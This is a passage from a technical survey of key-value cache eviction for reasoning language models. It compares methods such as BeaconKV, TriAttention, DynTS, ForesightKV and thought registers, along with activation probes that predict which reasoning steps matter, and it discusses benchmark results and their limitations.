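Replacing half of the recent queries with older ones added 13 percentage points and took little extra time. The older queries evidently contain information about what the model will read later that the latest ones lack. Saving the first queries of the sequence instead was usually much less effective. With Qwen3-14B and a budget of 1,024, saving the first queries solved 23.8% of the AIME problems, while BeaconKV solved 57.9%. For the Llama-based model, though, the two methods were almost level, at 44.6% and 45.0%.

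The advantage extends to code. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B scored 54.4% with the full cache. With a budget of about 2,000 tokens, it scored 51.1% using BeaconKV and 44.8% using RPC. With about 1,000 tokens, it scored 42.2% and 29.9% respectively, so BeaconKV kept a clear lead over RPC but lost more than a fifth of the full cache's accuracy. The larger budget cut peak memory for 14 simultaneous sequences from 77.0 GB to 13.3 GB.

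In this set-up, eviction removes only output tokens, so the question is always kept. If that was also true for RPC, BeaconKV's lead over it would have to come from keeping parts of the reasoning that had received little recent attention, not from protecting the question. That would support the view better than a count of how often attention weights rise and fall.

### Forecasting attention from distance

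*TriAttention* (2026) does not use observed attention. It relies on the finding that, before RoPE rotates them, a given head's queries are almost the same whatever the text. In about 85% of the heads of Qwen3-8B, averaging the query vectors gave a vector more than 95% as long as the queries' own average length, which is possible only if nearly all of them point the same way. A typical query, measured beforehand on any sample of text, can therefore be used in place of future ones.

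RoPE splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates pair $f$ at its own speed $\omega_f$. Let $\bar{q}_f$ be that pair in the typical query and $k_f$ the same pair in a cached key, and let $\phi_f$ be the angle between them before rotation. At a distance of $\Delta$ tokens, the predicted comparison score is

$$S(k, \Delta) = \sum_f \|\bar{q}_f\| \, \|k_f\| \cos(\omega_f \Delta + \phi_f)$$

Suppose a head had a single pair that rotated once every 1,000 tokens, and a key that lined up exactly with the typical query. The score would be highest at distance 0, lowest at 500 and highest again at 1,000. A rule based on recent attention would evict the token around distance 500, while the formula predicts that its score will rise again. In a real head, the score is a sum over many pairs that rotate at different speeds.

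Because a later query could need a key at any distance, TriAttention averages the key's score over 17 future offsets, doubling from 1 to 65,536 tokens ahead. It then adds a term for the key vector's length, which has more weight in heads whose queries vary. Every 128 tokens, the system keeps the keys with the highest totals.

The forecast is informative but rough. To test it, the researchers replaced both the queries and the keys with their averages and compared the predicted curve with real scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The correlation averaged just over 0.5 across heads. In Qwen3-8B, it exceeded 0.7 in only 13% of heads and 0.9 in fewer than 1%. Measuring the typical query on the HTML of Google's homepage worked about as well as measuring it on chat conversations. This is convenient for deployment, but it means the typical query contains nothing about the problem the model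 is solving, so any such information has to come from the cached keys.

The method relies heavily on the distance forecast. Without it, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 42.1% to 18.8%. The evidence for looking far ahead is weaker. Accuracy was 41.7% with offsets of up to 128 tokens, 48.8% with offsets of up to 4,096, and 45.8% with the full range. The full range had scored 42.1% in the main comparison, so differences of a few points may be noise.

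Qwen3-8B solved 40.8% of AIME 2025 problems with the full cache. With 2,048 cached tokens, it solved 32.9% using TriAttention, 20.0% using SnapKV and 17.5% using R-KV. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, TriAttention beat LazyEviction by two problems with 10% of the cache (40.0% to 33.3%) and by one problem with 30% (46.7% to 43.3%).

### Long gaps and real dependence

Waiting takes up memory. In one measurement, LazyEviction had a budget of 2,048 tokens and a window of 175, so the newest tokens always took up about 9% of the budget. The cache could also grow beyond the budget between evictions. To cover gaps of 2,000 tokens this way, the system would have to reserve almost the whole budget for recent text. Even widening the window from 25 to 32 on GSM8K, or from 52 to 64 on MATH-500, lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. *TriAttention* treats this decline as evidence that observing more queries doesn't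 help, but the wider window also left less of the fixed budget for older tokens.

Interval tracking can also miss tokens that matter, because it cannot anticipate a gap much longer than any the token has already had. For a token with an MRI of 40, the first term of the score falls to 0.007 after 200 quiet steps. A long gap is recorded only if the token survives it, and the tokens with the longest gaps are the least likely to survive. A result that the model writes once and first uses 1,000 steps later has an MRI of 0 until then. By design, the window covers the gaps of only 80% of tokens.

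BeaconKV and TriAttention can keep a token through a gap of any length if future queries resemble the saved or average ones. They would still fail when a new kind of query needs an old token. *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) takes the pessimistic view that reasoning reuses early steps "unpredictably and non-monotonically", so no scoring rule can make eviction safe and the system should move tokens to cheaper memory instead. BeaconKV's gains show that some returns to importance are predictable, but given its losses at small budgets, many others may not be.

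A return of attention also doesn't prove that the answer depended on the token. The model may attend again to a plan it didn't need, or to a token whose value vector adds almost nothing. To test for dependence, researchers would have to delete tokens during the gap in attention and see whether the answer changed. Yu and colleagues did remove cached entries one at a time, but they measured the effect over only the next eight steps, which is too short to assess a token that regains attention after 100.

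The closest thing to such a test is a task in which the dependence is known in advance. The TriAttention researchers had Qwen3-8B simulate a depth-first search, which follows one branch of a network to its end and then backtracks, and report the path from the start to its current position. To backtrack correctly, the model has to recover nodes it recorded much earlier. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, R-KV's accuracy dropped from about 61% at 14 steps of the search to 31% at 16. TriAttention matched the full cache up to 16 steps and fell behind only beyond 18. Old tokens clearly matter in this task, but the researchers designed it to require them, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary competition problems do.

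## The view that a model registers a step's importance as it writes it

Attention scores reveal little about the newest tokens, so most eviction rules keep them and judge them later. A model's activations, the vectors each layer computes for each token, are available immediately. If they indicated whether a step would matter later, a system could judge the step as soon as the model wrote it.

Kolawole and Smith use a change in activations to manage memory in this way, but Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*. They used finished traces to identify which steps were needed for the answer, then trained probes (small classifiers) to recognise those steps from activations alone. They tested five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters on MATH-500 and on HARP, a larger set of competition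 problems.

### Core subsequences

Nikankin and colleagues define a step as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. Reasoning traces are so repetitive that deleting one step, or replacing it with filler or a paraphrase, seldom has any effect. They therefore looked for a "core subsequence", a small set of steps that is enough on its own. A candidate set $T$ has to pass two tests.

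The first is sufficiency. The model receives the question, the steps in $T$ and a phrase such as "So the answer is", and completes the answer five times. Sufficiency is the fraction of correct completions. This test alone would accept a single sentence that gives away the answer, so the second test, attainability, measures whether the model could plausibly have written $T$. It uses perplexity (PPL), which is higher the less probable a model finds a text:

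$$\text{Attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\text{PPL}(T \mid x) - \text{PPL}(o \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(a^* \mid x) - \text{PPL}(o \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $o$ is the full trace, and $a^*$ is the correct answer stated with no reasoning. If the full trace has a perplexity of 2, the bare answer 12 and the shortened trace 3.5, attainability is 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85. The core subsequence is the shortest one that scores at least 0.8 on both tests.

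Before searching for cores, the researchers kept only traces that ended in the correct answer, on problems where the model failed at least four times out of five when it had to answer without reasoning. They also deleted "shortcut" steps, which state the answer or are enough on their own to support it, and discarded any trace that no longer supported the answer without them. This last filter kept 2,430 of 3,578 HARP traces for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but only 938 of 2,808 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

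Finally, they cut each trace down to its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch that passes both tests. This removes the checking that models often do after finding their answer. On HARP, the prefix averaged 34% to 64% of the steps, depending on the model.

### From influence scores to labels

A prefix of $p$ steps has $2^p$ subsets, far too many to test, so the researchers used a score to guide the search. The influence of step $s_i$ on a later step $s_j$ is

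$$I(s_i, s_j) = \left\| \frac{\partial \sum_{t \in s_j} P_t}{\partial E_{s_i}} \right\|$$

$P_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and $E_{s_i}$ contains the input vectors of the tokens in $s_i$. The score measures how much a small change in the earlier step would change the probabilities in the later one.

The search begins at the last step of the prefix and works backwards, adding the earlier steps that most influence each step already included. It tries to cover 10% of the influence first, then 20% and so on, and stops as soon as the selection passes both tests. It labels the remaining steps "removable".

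In the second stage, the search ranks the selected steps by their average influence on later steps and tries deleting them one at a time, starting with the lowest. A step stays deleted if the remaining steps still pass both tests. Otherwise, the search restores it to try again later. When no further deletion succeeds, the remaining steps form the core and are labelled "important". Steps deleted in this stage get no label, because the researchers wanted clear examples of both extremes. On average, these unlabelled steps make up 40% to 53% of the prefix.

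The researchers compared this procedure with two others. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model from Google, selected and ranked the steps based on their text. The other tried deletions in random order. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the sufficient prefix. R1 stands for the distilled DeepSeek models.

| Dataset | Order of deletion | GPT-OSS-20B | R1 1.5B | R1 7B | R1 14B | OLMo-3 7B |
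|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | Activations | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
| HARP | Random | 26.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 32.1 | 24.1 |
| HARP | Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500 | Activations | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500 | Random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500 | Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that activations identify importance more precisely than text does. But ranking steps by activations improves on random order by only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points in nine of the ten comparisons, and random order does better in the tenth. On HARP, where GPT-OSS-20B's average prefix has about 62 steps, the core is roughly 16 steps with random order and 14 with activations. Random order also gives better results than Gemini in every comparison, although it uses no information about the steps. The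 repeated testing evidently accounts for most of the reduction in core size, so core size is a poor measure of how well a ranking identifies important steps.

The labels also depend on the order of deletion. If two steps state the same result, deleting either one makes the other essential. Chance affects the labels too, because each test uses only five completions. Steps that lead to the right answer 60% of the time will still produce at least four correct completions out of five in about a third of tests.

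### Reading importance from activations

To train the probes, the researchers ran each question and its prefix through the model and averaged the activations over the tokens of each step. Each probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes these averages from every layer of the model and labels the step important or removable. The data contained equal numbers of both kinds of step, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

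The probes were right 80.0% to 82.5% of the time on HARP and 80.5% to 83.8% on MATH-500. When the model processed each step alone, without the question or earlier steps, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points according to the paper's summary and by 8 to 25 according to its detailed results. A step's importance therefore depends heavily on what came before it. "Let's compute vectors" was an important step in one trace, and "Let's analyze" was removable in another.

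The argument that a model registers a step's importance as it writes it relies on causal attention. A step's activations depend only on its own tokens and earlier ones, so the probe's input can't contain the later use it is meant to predict. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) explains, for a similar procedure, that running a finished trace through the model preserves the hidden state at every position, so it doesn't matter that the researchers extracted the activations afterwards. The hidden states don't match exactly here because the researchers had already deleted the shortcut steps, which slightly changes the context of later steps.

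Gemini was much worse at judging individual steps, with an accuracy of at most 60%. In one version of the test, it saw the whole trace, including later steps that might use the one being judged, so it had information the probe lacked. But it had no training on the labels, while the probe learned from thousands of examples.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge a step's importance from text. They measured importance by how much a step changed the reasoning model's chance of reaching its final answer, estimated from repeated continuations. One remark about a possible mistake in the problem's set-up left that chance unchanged, while a similar remark about the coordinates of a point raised it from about 52% to 94%. The trained models came close to the best achievable score on responses with wrong answers, but recovered only a small part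 of the available signal on correct ones. Nikankin and colleagues used only correct traces, where importance seems harder to judge from text.

Even so, their own experiments suggest that the text contains the information. They had each model process traces written by the others and trained a new probe on its activations. These probes were about as accurate as those trained on the activations of the model that wrote the trace. The second model had only the text, so a model that did not write the trace can recover most of the information the probe uses. It may also be practical to use a small model to judge a larger one's steps, since the result also held for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

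However, the models do not encode importance in the same way. When the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and applied the second model's existing probe, accuracy fell to between 50% and 70%, compared with 77% to 83% for the same kind of probe on the model it was trained on. Each model would probably need a separately trained probe.

### How much the probes show

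The labels come from the model's gradients and the probe's input comes from the model's activations, so the probe might have learned only to reproduce the influence ranking. To check this, the researchers trained new probes on labels from the random-order procedure. Accuracy was about the same on HARP, at 80% to 83%, and two to six points lower on MATH-500, at 75% to 80%. Probes trained on randomly assigned labels stayed at 50%. This is good evidence that the signal reflects which steps the model can do without, rather than how the steps were ranked.

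Some of the probe's accuracy may still come from wording. Probes on a network of the same design with random weights did worse than those on the trained models, but still better than chance. Such a network can't follow an argument, but its activations vary with the words in a step and their positions. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but differences in format explained the entire result. Nikankin and colleagues tested several surface features, including a step's position, length, numbers and similarity to earlier steps. A regression that combined them did better than chance but much worse than the probe, so these features explain only part of its success.

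The data split may also inflate the probes' accuracy. The researchers put 80% of the labelled steps in the training set and 20% in the test set, so steps from one trace could appear in both. If most steps in a trace are removable, a probe could gain accuracy by recognising the problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) prevents this in its own probes by using grouped cross-validation, which keeps related examples together. The researchers also reported the highest test accuracy from 30 passes through the training data.

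A more serious problem for live use is that the researchers selected the traces and steps with hindsight. They never tested the probe on steps from failed attempts, from the checking after the prefix, or from the large unlabelled middle group. (The random-order procedure has no first stage, so its "removable" label presumably includes some of that middle group, which would make those results more reassuring.) The models also always chose the most probable next token, so the text so far determined the rest of the trace, including which steps it would use. Reasoning models usually sample tokens randomly instead, so one step can lead to several continuations that use different earlier steps, which should make prediction harder.

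An accuracy of 80% on single steps is also too low for eviction. Suppose a core has 14 steps and a probe recognises each with a probability of 80%. The probe would miss about three of them on average, and if its errors were independent, it would keep all 14 in only about 4% of traces. Repetition elsewhere in the trace might make up for some of the losses. A more cautious system could delete only the steps that the probe rates as almost certainly removable, but it would save less memory.

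Removing a step from the text also differs from evicting it from a cache. When the researchers delete a step, the model processes the remaining text afresh, so later steps lose any information they had taken from it. They would keep that information after an eviction, which makes the removal test too strict in this respect. The test is also too lenient in another respect, because sufficiency measures only whether the model can answer now, not whether it could have carried on reasoning. Attainability should help, since later steps become improbable without the steps they depend on. But raising its threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 barely changed the size of the cores, so it probably excluded few deletions.

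Nikankin and colleagues used only mathematical problems and did not use the probes to manage a cache, though they suggest that probes could remove steps during generation. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* provides some support for the result under another definition of importance, reporting that probes on hidden states can also predict importance measured by resampling.

### Deleting one token at a time

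Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, applied a similar deletion test to single tokens. Their procedure, greedy pruning, starts from a finished trace with a correct answer. It tries deleting each remaining token in turn, measures how probable the model finds what is left, and permanently deletes the token whose loss does the least damage. It then repeats the whole process on the shorter trace. With question $Q$, remaining reasoning tokens $R_K$ and answer $A$, the main version tries to preserve

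$$\log P(R_K, A \mid Q)$$

An alternative preserves only the probability of the answer, $\log P(A \mid Q, R_K)$. The order of deletion ranks the tokens, with the most important deleted last.

The method is far too slow to use during generation. Removing 30% of a 250-token trace takes about 16,000 evaluations, and processing 8,000 such traces took 20 hours on eight H100 GPUs. The experiments therefore used ordinary instruction-tuned models and traces of up to about 500 tokens, much shorter than those of current reasoning models.

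To check the ranking, Singh and Hakkani-Tür trained weaker models on the shortened traces and measured how well they solved new problems. They compared greedy pruning with four other ways of choosing tokens:

- accumulated attention, adapted from H2O;
- surprisal, which deletes the tokens that the model found most predictable;
- TokenSkip, which uses a classifier trained on labels from GPT-4;
- random deletion.

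At equal lengths, models trained on greedily pruned traces did best on school word problems, competition mathematics and a test covering many subjects. This is indirect evidence about importance, since one model can learn well from a trace that doesn't contain exactly what another model needed.

The comparison with surprisal is the most relevant to early judgement, because a token's probability is available as soon as the model writes it. Pruning by surprisal did badly when the researchers removed many tokens. It tended to delete numbers and symbols early, whereas greedy pruning kept them and deleted pronouns first. How easily a token can be predicted from earlier text is a poor guide to how useful it will be later. In "17 × 4 = 68", for instance, the result is easy to predict from the multiplication, but later steps may need it.

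Singh and Hakkani-Tür also found that the ranking changes as the trace shrinks. Scores calculated on the full trace predicted later deletions less well than scores updated along the way. A token's value therefore depends on which others remain. For example, a repeated step becomes essential once its duplicate is deleted. A score assigned once, when the model writes a token, would not reflect such changes.

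Their strongest result for attention came from a small network trained to predict the damage from deleting a token. Its input was the average attention the token received from all later tokens, listed separately for every head in every layer. After training on 200 word problems, its predictions for 1,000 others correlated at 0.88 with the measured damage. The H2O baseline also used attention from all later tokens but summed it across heads, so some of the useful information may lie in which heads attend to a token.

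Singh and Hakkani-Tür suggest that token importance may be partly accessible during generation. Their predictor doesn't test this, because none of its input exists yet when the model has just written a token. The correlation of 0.88 therefore shows only how well a token's importance can be estimated from attention afterward.

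## The view that a predictor can be trained on finished traces

Once a trace is finished, researchers can calculate how much attention each token later received. They can then train a small network, much like the probes for step importance, to estimate that amount from information available before the trace was finished. During generation, the network estimates this amount for each token, and the system evicts the tokens with the lowest estimates.

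DynTS, which Guo, Chen and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, applies this idea to answer attention.

### How much of a finished trace the answer needs

Since only 21.1% of the reasoning tokens in their example trace had above-average answer attention, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model could answer without the rest. They took finished traces from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, R1-Llama (8 billion parameters) and R1-Qwen (7 billion). They summed each token's answer attention over all layers and heads and kept only the highest-ranking tokens, varying the share kept from 2% to 50%. The model then had to answer directly from the question and the kept tokens. With the top 30%, accuracy was almost as high as with the whole trace on all six benchmarks. It was much lower with randomly selected tokens or the lowest-ranking ones.

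The top 30% may do so well partly because it contains the answer. Reasoning models usually state their result before they end the trace, and the answer tokens are likely to attend to that statement. Nikankin and colleagues deleted such shortcut steps before they looked for important ones, but this test left them in. Like the sufficiency test, this test measures only whether the model can answer once the reasoning is complete.

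### How DynTS predicts answer attention

The predictor is a three-layer network attached to the end of the model. For each token, the model's last layer produces a hidden state, the vector from which the model chooses the next token. The predictor takes the same vector and outputs a single number $s_j$, its estimate of the token's answer attention. Training minimises the average squared error over the $L$ reasoning tokens of a finished trace:

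$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(I(t_j)-s_j\right)^2$$

The researchers sampled five traces for each training problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and kept only those that ended in a correct answer. This left about 7,100 traces for each model. They trained the predictor without changing the model.

For R1-Llama, the predictor has about 50 million parameters, less than 1% of the model's total. Once the system has evicted 192 tokens, the predictor saves at least as much computation as it uses, because each later token attends to fewer entries.

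By the end of training, the 30% of tokens with the highest predictions included more than 80% of the true top fifth for R1-Llama. For R1-Qwen, reaching that level required the top 40%. These figures come from the training curves, so accuracy on new problems may be lower. A predictor could also achieve some of this accuracy by recognising types of word, since nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make up a much larger share of the high-ranking tokens than of the low-ranking ones.

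DynTS divides the cache into three windows. The question window holds the question's tokens, which the system never evicts. The local window holds the newest tokens, and the selection window holds the reasoning tokens in between. When the cache is full, the system keeps the highest-scoring 30% (R1-Llama) or 40% (R1-Qwen) of the selection window and evicts the rest. On the harder benchmarks, the budget was 5,000 tokens, including a local window of 2,000. With a question of 200 tokens, the selection window would hold 2,800 tokens, of which the system would keep 840 for R1-Llama. A token's score never changes, but the system ranks it against newer tokens each time the cache fills up.

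### What the predictor adds

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, with five attempts per problem. The lower rows are versions of DynTS with one part removed or changed. SnapKV is the decoding version from Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues.

| Method | R1-Llama | R1-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 61.6 | 65.5 |
| DynTS | 61.9 | 65.3 |
| R-KV | 59.6 | 62.2 |
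| SnapKV | 56.3 | 63.2 |
| H2O | 55.9 | 61.6 |
| DynTS, empty selection window | 59.6 | 63.5 |
| DynTS, random tokens in selection window | 42.2 | 61.9 |
| DynTS, lowest-scoring tokens in selection window | 39.8 | 57.6 |
| DynTS, no question window | 39.8 | 62.6 |
| DynTS, no local window | 59.0 | 61.6 |

DynTS matched the full cache on both models and generated 1.9 and 1.6 times as many tokens per second. The predictor was trained only on mathematics but also worked for code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, DynTS scored 1.2 points below the full cache with R1-Llama and 0.8 below with R1-Qwen.

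However, little of this accuracy depends on the predictor. With only the question and the local window in the cache, the models still averaged 59.6% and 63.5%, so the selected tokens added 2.3 and 1.8 points. This version tied with R-KV on R1-Llama and beat every competing method on R1-Qwen. Much of DynTS's lead over those methods may therefore come from keeping the question in the cache.

The results for random and lowest-scoring tokens are hard to explain. On R1-Llama, adding randomly chosen older tokens to the question and the local window lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 42.2%. Guo and colleagues conclude that redundant tokens do harm, but Wang and colleagues found that random eviction works well as long as the question stays. Both results are close to the 39.8% for the version without the question, so these versions may have somehow lost the question too.

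MATH-500 separates DynTS from R-KV more clearly than AIME 2024 does. On AIME 2024, the 95% confidence interval for R1-Llama runs from 41.4% to 57.2% with DynTS and from 37.9% to 50.1% with R-KV, so the two overlap widely. On MATH-500, the intervals are 86.1% to 88.1% and 84.4% to 86.0%, which do not overlap.

### Tokens that only later reasoning needs

Answer attention misses tokens that only later reasoning needs, so even a perfect predictor of it would cause some harmful evictions, and more training data would not prevent them. Suppose a model lists five constraints early in a trace, tests possible solutions against them for the next 8,000 tokens, and then writes an answer that mentions only the solution that passed. The constraints would receive almost no answer attention. DynTS would keep them while they were in the local window, but a perfect predictor would then score them very low,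 and the system would evict them with thousands of tokens of testing still to come.

Dong and colleagues avoid the problem by training ForesightKV to predict Golden Eviction's scores, which reflect the peak attention an entry receives over the rest of the trace. ForesightKV also rescores every entry at each eviction, once every 256 tokens, so an entry's score can rise or fall as the reasoning continues.

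Each group of attention heads that share keys and values has its own scorer, a small network with 16 hidden units. Its input is the entry's key and value vectors, plus six measures per head of the attention the entry has received. Four of these measure attention from the last 8, 16, 32 and 256 tokens, and the other two are running totals, one of which discounts older attention.

Eviction depends only on the order of the scores, so the training compares entries in pairs. If entry $i$ has a higher future score $F_i$ than entry $j$, its predicted score $s_i$ should exceed $s_j$ by at least a margin $m$:

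$$\sum_{F_i > F_j} \max\bigl(0,\; m - (s_i - s_j)\bigr)$$

The margin is 0.01. If the scorer gives the more important entry 0.40 and the other 0.30, the pair adds nothing to the loss. If it gives them 0.30 and 0.35, the pair adds 0.06.

### Correcting for the effects of eviction

These labels have a flaw, because Golden Eviction takes its attention weights from a model with a full cache. Once a system starts evicting entries, the model's internal states change, and the best entries to keep may change with them. Dong and colleagues therefore added a reinforcement learning stage. They ran the scorers on finished traces, sampled eight series of evictions for each trace, and used GRPO to reinforce the series that did the least damage.

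The damage measure uses tokens that the model had originally predicted with confidence, because eviction affected these most. With R-KV and a budget of 1,024 tokens, the prediction error on confident tokens in mathematical text rose by 147%, compared with 52% for other tokens. In one case, the model's most probable continuation of 8 × 9 × 5 × 7 was 8520 instead of 2520. The penalty sums the squared increases in error over all confident tokens whose error rose by more than a set amount, so a few severe mistakes count for more than many small ones.

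With a budget of 1,024, Qwen3-4B solved 51.7% of AIME 2024 and 40.9% of AIME 2025 after the first stage of training. The second stage raised these scores to 54.5% and 42.3%, but it slightly lowered both when the researchers based the reward on the error over all tokens instead. R-KV reached only 44.8% on AIME 2024 with twice the budget.

The scorers learned from mathematics alone but kept their advantage on other subjects. On GPQA, with a budget of about 1,000 tokens, ForesightKV scored 45.2%, compared with 54.6% for the full cache and 25.2% for H2O, the best of the fixed rules. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 55.7%, compared with 34.4% for R-KV. Scoring also takes little time, 2.7% of the total running time in one test.

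The best evidence for training a predictor comes from an ablation. When the key and value vectors were removed and the scorer used only the attention measures, accuracy fell by 14 points to 37.5% on one AIME set and by 18 points to 22.9% on the other. An entry's key and value vectors therefore carry information about its future use that past attention does not.

Some of ForesightKV's lead over fixed rules may come simply from keeping the question in the cache. Only the newest 256 entries are exempt from eviction, so a fixed rule can evict the question, whereas a trained scorer can learn to keep it. The fixed rules may also have done unusually badly in these experiments. RPC solved 36.7% of AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B and a budget of about 2,000 tokens, but Kim, Kim and colleagues measured 51.3% for the same method, model and budget in their BeaconKV study. ForesightKV's score at that budget,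 70.2%, is still higher than BeaconKV's 64.6%, although the set-ups differ.

### Scores that fade with age

*Cache What Lasts* (2025) fixes a token's score when the model writes it but lets the token's influence decline over time. A small network, the retention gate, computes a score $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1 from the embedding of token $i$. At step $t$, the token's contribution to attention is multiplied by $\beta_i^{\,t-i}$. A token with a score of 0.999 keeps 37% of its weight after 1,000 tokens, while one with a score of 0.99 keeps 37% after 100 tokens and almost none after 1,000.

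In *Make Each Token Count*, the gated model learns to reproduce the output of a model with a full cache, without attention labels for the gates. A penalty applies whenever a head's decayed scores add up to more than its budget, which forces the gates to give most tokens low scores. Since the decay never reverses, a token that the model will need again after a long gap has to keep a high score throughout the gap.

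### Passing importance from token to token

Kim and Park also look for tokens that matter to later reasoning, but their method, PRKV, needs no training. It uses PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. PRKV gives a token a high score if it has strong connections to other high-scoring tokens.

In the version that did best on reasoning, the connections come from a window of recent queries. If $A_{qi}$ is the attention weight from recent query $q$ to cached token $i$, the connection between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

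$$S_{ij} = \sum_q A_{qi}A_{qj}$$

This is large when the same queries attend to both tokens. Dividing each row of $S$ by its total gives a table $Q$ of shares, and the method then updates the scores $r$ several times:

$$r \leftarrow 0.85\, rQ + 0.15\, u$$

Here $u$ is a set of starting scores that favours the most recent tokens. A condition that has received little attention can gain importance this way if the queries that attend to it also attend to a heavily used equation. Finally, PRKV multiplies each score by the length of the token's value vector, since a very short vector adds little to the output however much attention the token gets.

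On a collection of essays, these scores were better than direct attention at predicting which tokens Llama-3.1-8B would attend to later. On MATH-500, R1-Qwen scored 52.4% with an eighth of the cache, the same as with the full cache, while the best competing method scored 46.0%. But outputs were limited to about 4,000 tokens, which is probably why the full cache scored so low. The same model scored 91.3% in the DynTS experiments, where the limit was 16,384 tokens. On AIME 2025, with outputs of up to 32,000 tokens, most methods tied. At an eighth of the cache, TOVA solved 11 of the 30 problems and PRKV solved seven.

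It is also unclear how much indirect importance an eviction rule should preserve. Treating a step as important because it produced an important result wastes part of the budget unless the model will return to the step itself. Recent queries that read both the step and the result are at best partial evidence that it will.

### Thought registers

Another approach is to train the model to mark the steps it has finished with. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (Jin, 2026) adds 16 special tokens, called thought registers, to a model's vocabulary. The model begins each reasoning step with one of them, and a register can hold only one step at a time. When the model reuses a register, the previous step in that register counts as dead, and the system frees its memory. For example, if the first three steps of a calculation use registers 0, 1 and 2, and the fourth uses register 0 again, the first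 step is dead.

The training data again come from finished traces. Google's Gemini Flash divided about 5,000 traces into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one relied on. An algorithm with access to all later steps then assigned the registers. It reused the register of a step that no later step needed or, if there was none, the register of the step whose next use was furthest away.

After the model had learned to imitate these traces, Jin used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and small caches:

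$$\text{reward} = \text{base} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{average number of tokens kept}}{\text{maximum length}}\right)$$

The base reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for no answer. A correct answer that kept a quarter of the maximum length in memory would earn 0.75. This stage needs no measure of importance, because the reward depends on whether the model solves the problem after discarding its own steps. The model also decides whether to keep a step only when it has to reuse the register, so the decision can draw on the reasoning that followed.

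The trained model, based on Qwen3-4B, solved 20.8% of AIME 2024 with an average of 1,586 tokens in the cache. A comparison model with a full cache solved 14.4% and kept 3,858. On AIME 2025, the scores were 19.2% and 17.1%. The comparison model was not trained with reinforcement learning, so the higher accuracy may not come from the registers, and the memory saving is the better-supported result.

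The evidence that the model learned which steps matter is only weak. In what appears to be a test before reinforcement learning, models trained on the dependence labels solved 17.1% of AIME 2025, while models trained to discard the oldest step each time solved 14.6%. Differences of two or three points may be noise, because a change that should have had no effect lowered accuracy by the same amount. The system frees memory in blocks of 64 tokens, so tokens from a dead step can remain in a block shared with a live one, and an optional feature hides these leftovers. When every step has its own blocks, there are no leftovers to hide, yet turning the feature on lowered accuracy from 18.3% to 15.8%.

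### A predictor that did no better than chance

Steele (2026), in *On the Limits of Learned Importance Scoring for KV Cache Compression*, reports the clear failure of a predictor with 1.7 million parameters. It estimated how much attention a token would receive over the next 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens. Its input included the token's key, the length of its value vector, its position and the recent context, but not the query about to read the cache. Steele trained it on 1,000 web texts using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

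Perplexity (lower is better) was 8.42 with the full cache. With half of the cache, it was 8.91 using the predictor, 8.89 using a random selection, and 8.85 using the first four tokens and the most recent ones. When Steele removed every input except position, the predictor also reached 8.85, so it had apparently learned little beyond the fact that position matters. By a rough estimate, a token's position gave 0.31 bits of information about the attention it would later receive, and its key gave only 0.12.

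Steele suggests the cause is a circular dependence. Future attention depends on future queries, which depend on what the model writes next. That text depends in part on the tokens the system has kept. A predictor without access to the current query has to average over all the ways the text might continue.

DynTS faces the same difficulty, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much it matters for reasoning. The texts were ordinary prose of up to 2,048 tokens, and at half the cache even random selection came within 0.07 of the best method, so the test could hardly distinguish good rules from bad ones. The finding about keys also conflicts with the results of ForesightKV, where key and value vectors contributed a lot. This may be because ForesightKV combines them with fresh attention measures at every eviction, which give its scorer some information about what the model is currently doing.

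### Fixed scores and endless loops

Kolawole and Smith compared a score fixed at writing with one that takes account of current queries. Their fixed score is a formula and not a trained predictor, but like DynTS's it comes from hidden states and never changes. It starts from the distance that the hidden state $h$ in layer $l$ moves between one token and the next:

$$g_l(t) = \lVert h_l(t) - h_l(t-1) \rVert$$

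In R1-Llama, large movements in layers 7 to 13 tended to mark passages that the answer needed, according to the overwriting test. Large movements in layers 18 to 25 tended to mark passages it could do without. The score is therefore the movement in layer 10 minus the movement in layer 21, after standardising each against the previous 64 tokens to remove a gradual drift along the trace:

$$s(t) = z_{10}(t) - z_{21}(t)$$

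The signal is weak. In runs where attention weights were also available, movement in layer 10 correlated with importance at 0.14 and movement in layer 21 at −0.11, each with a standard error of about 0.11. The correlation for accumulated attention was weaker, at 0.05.

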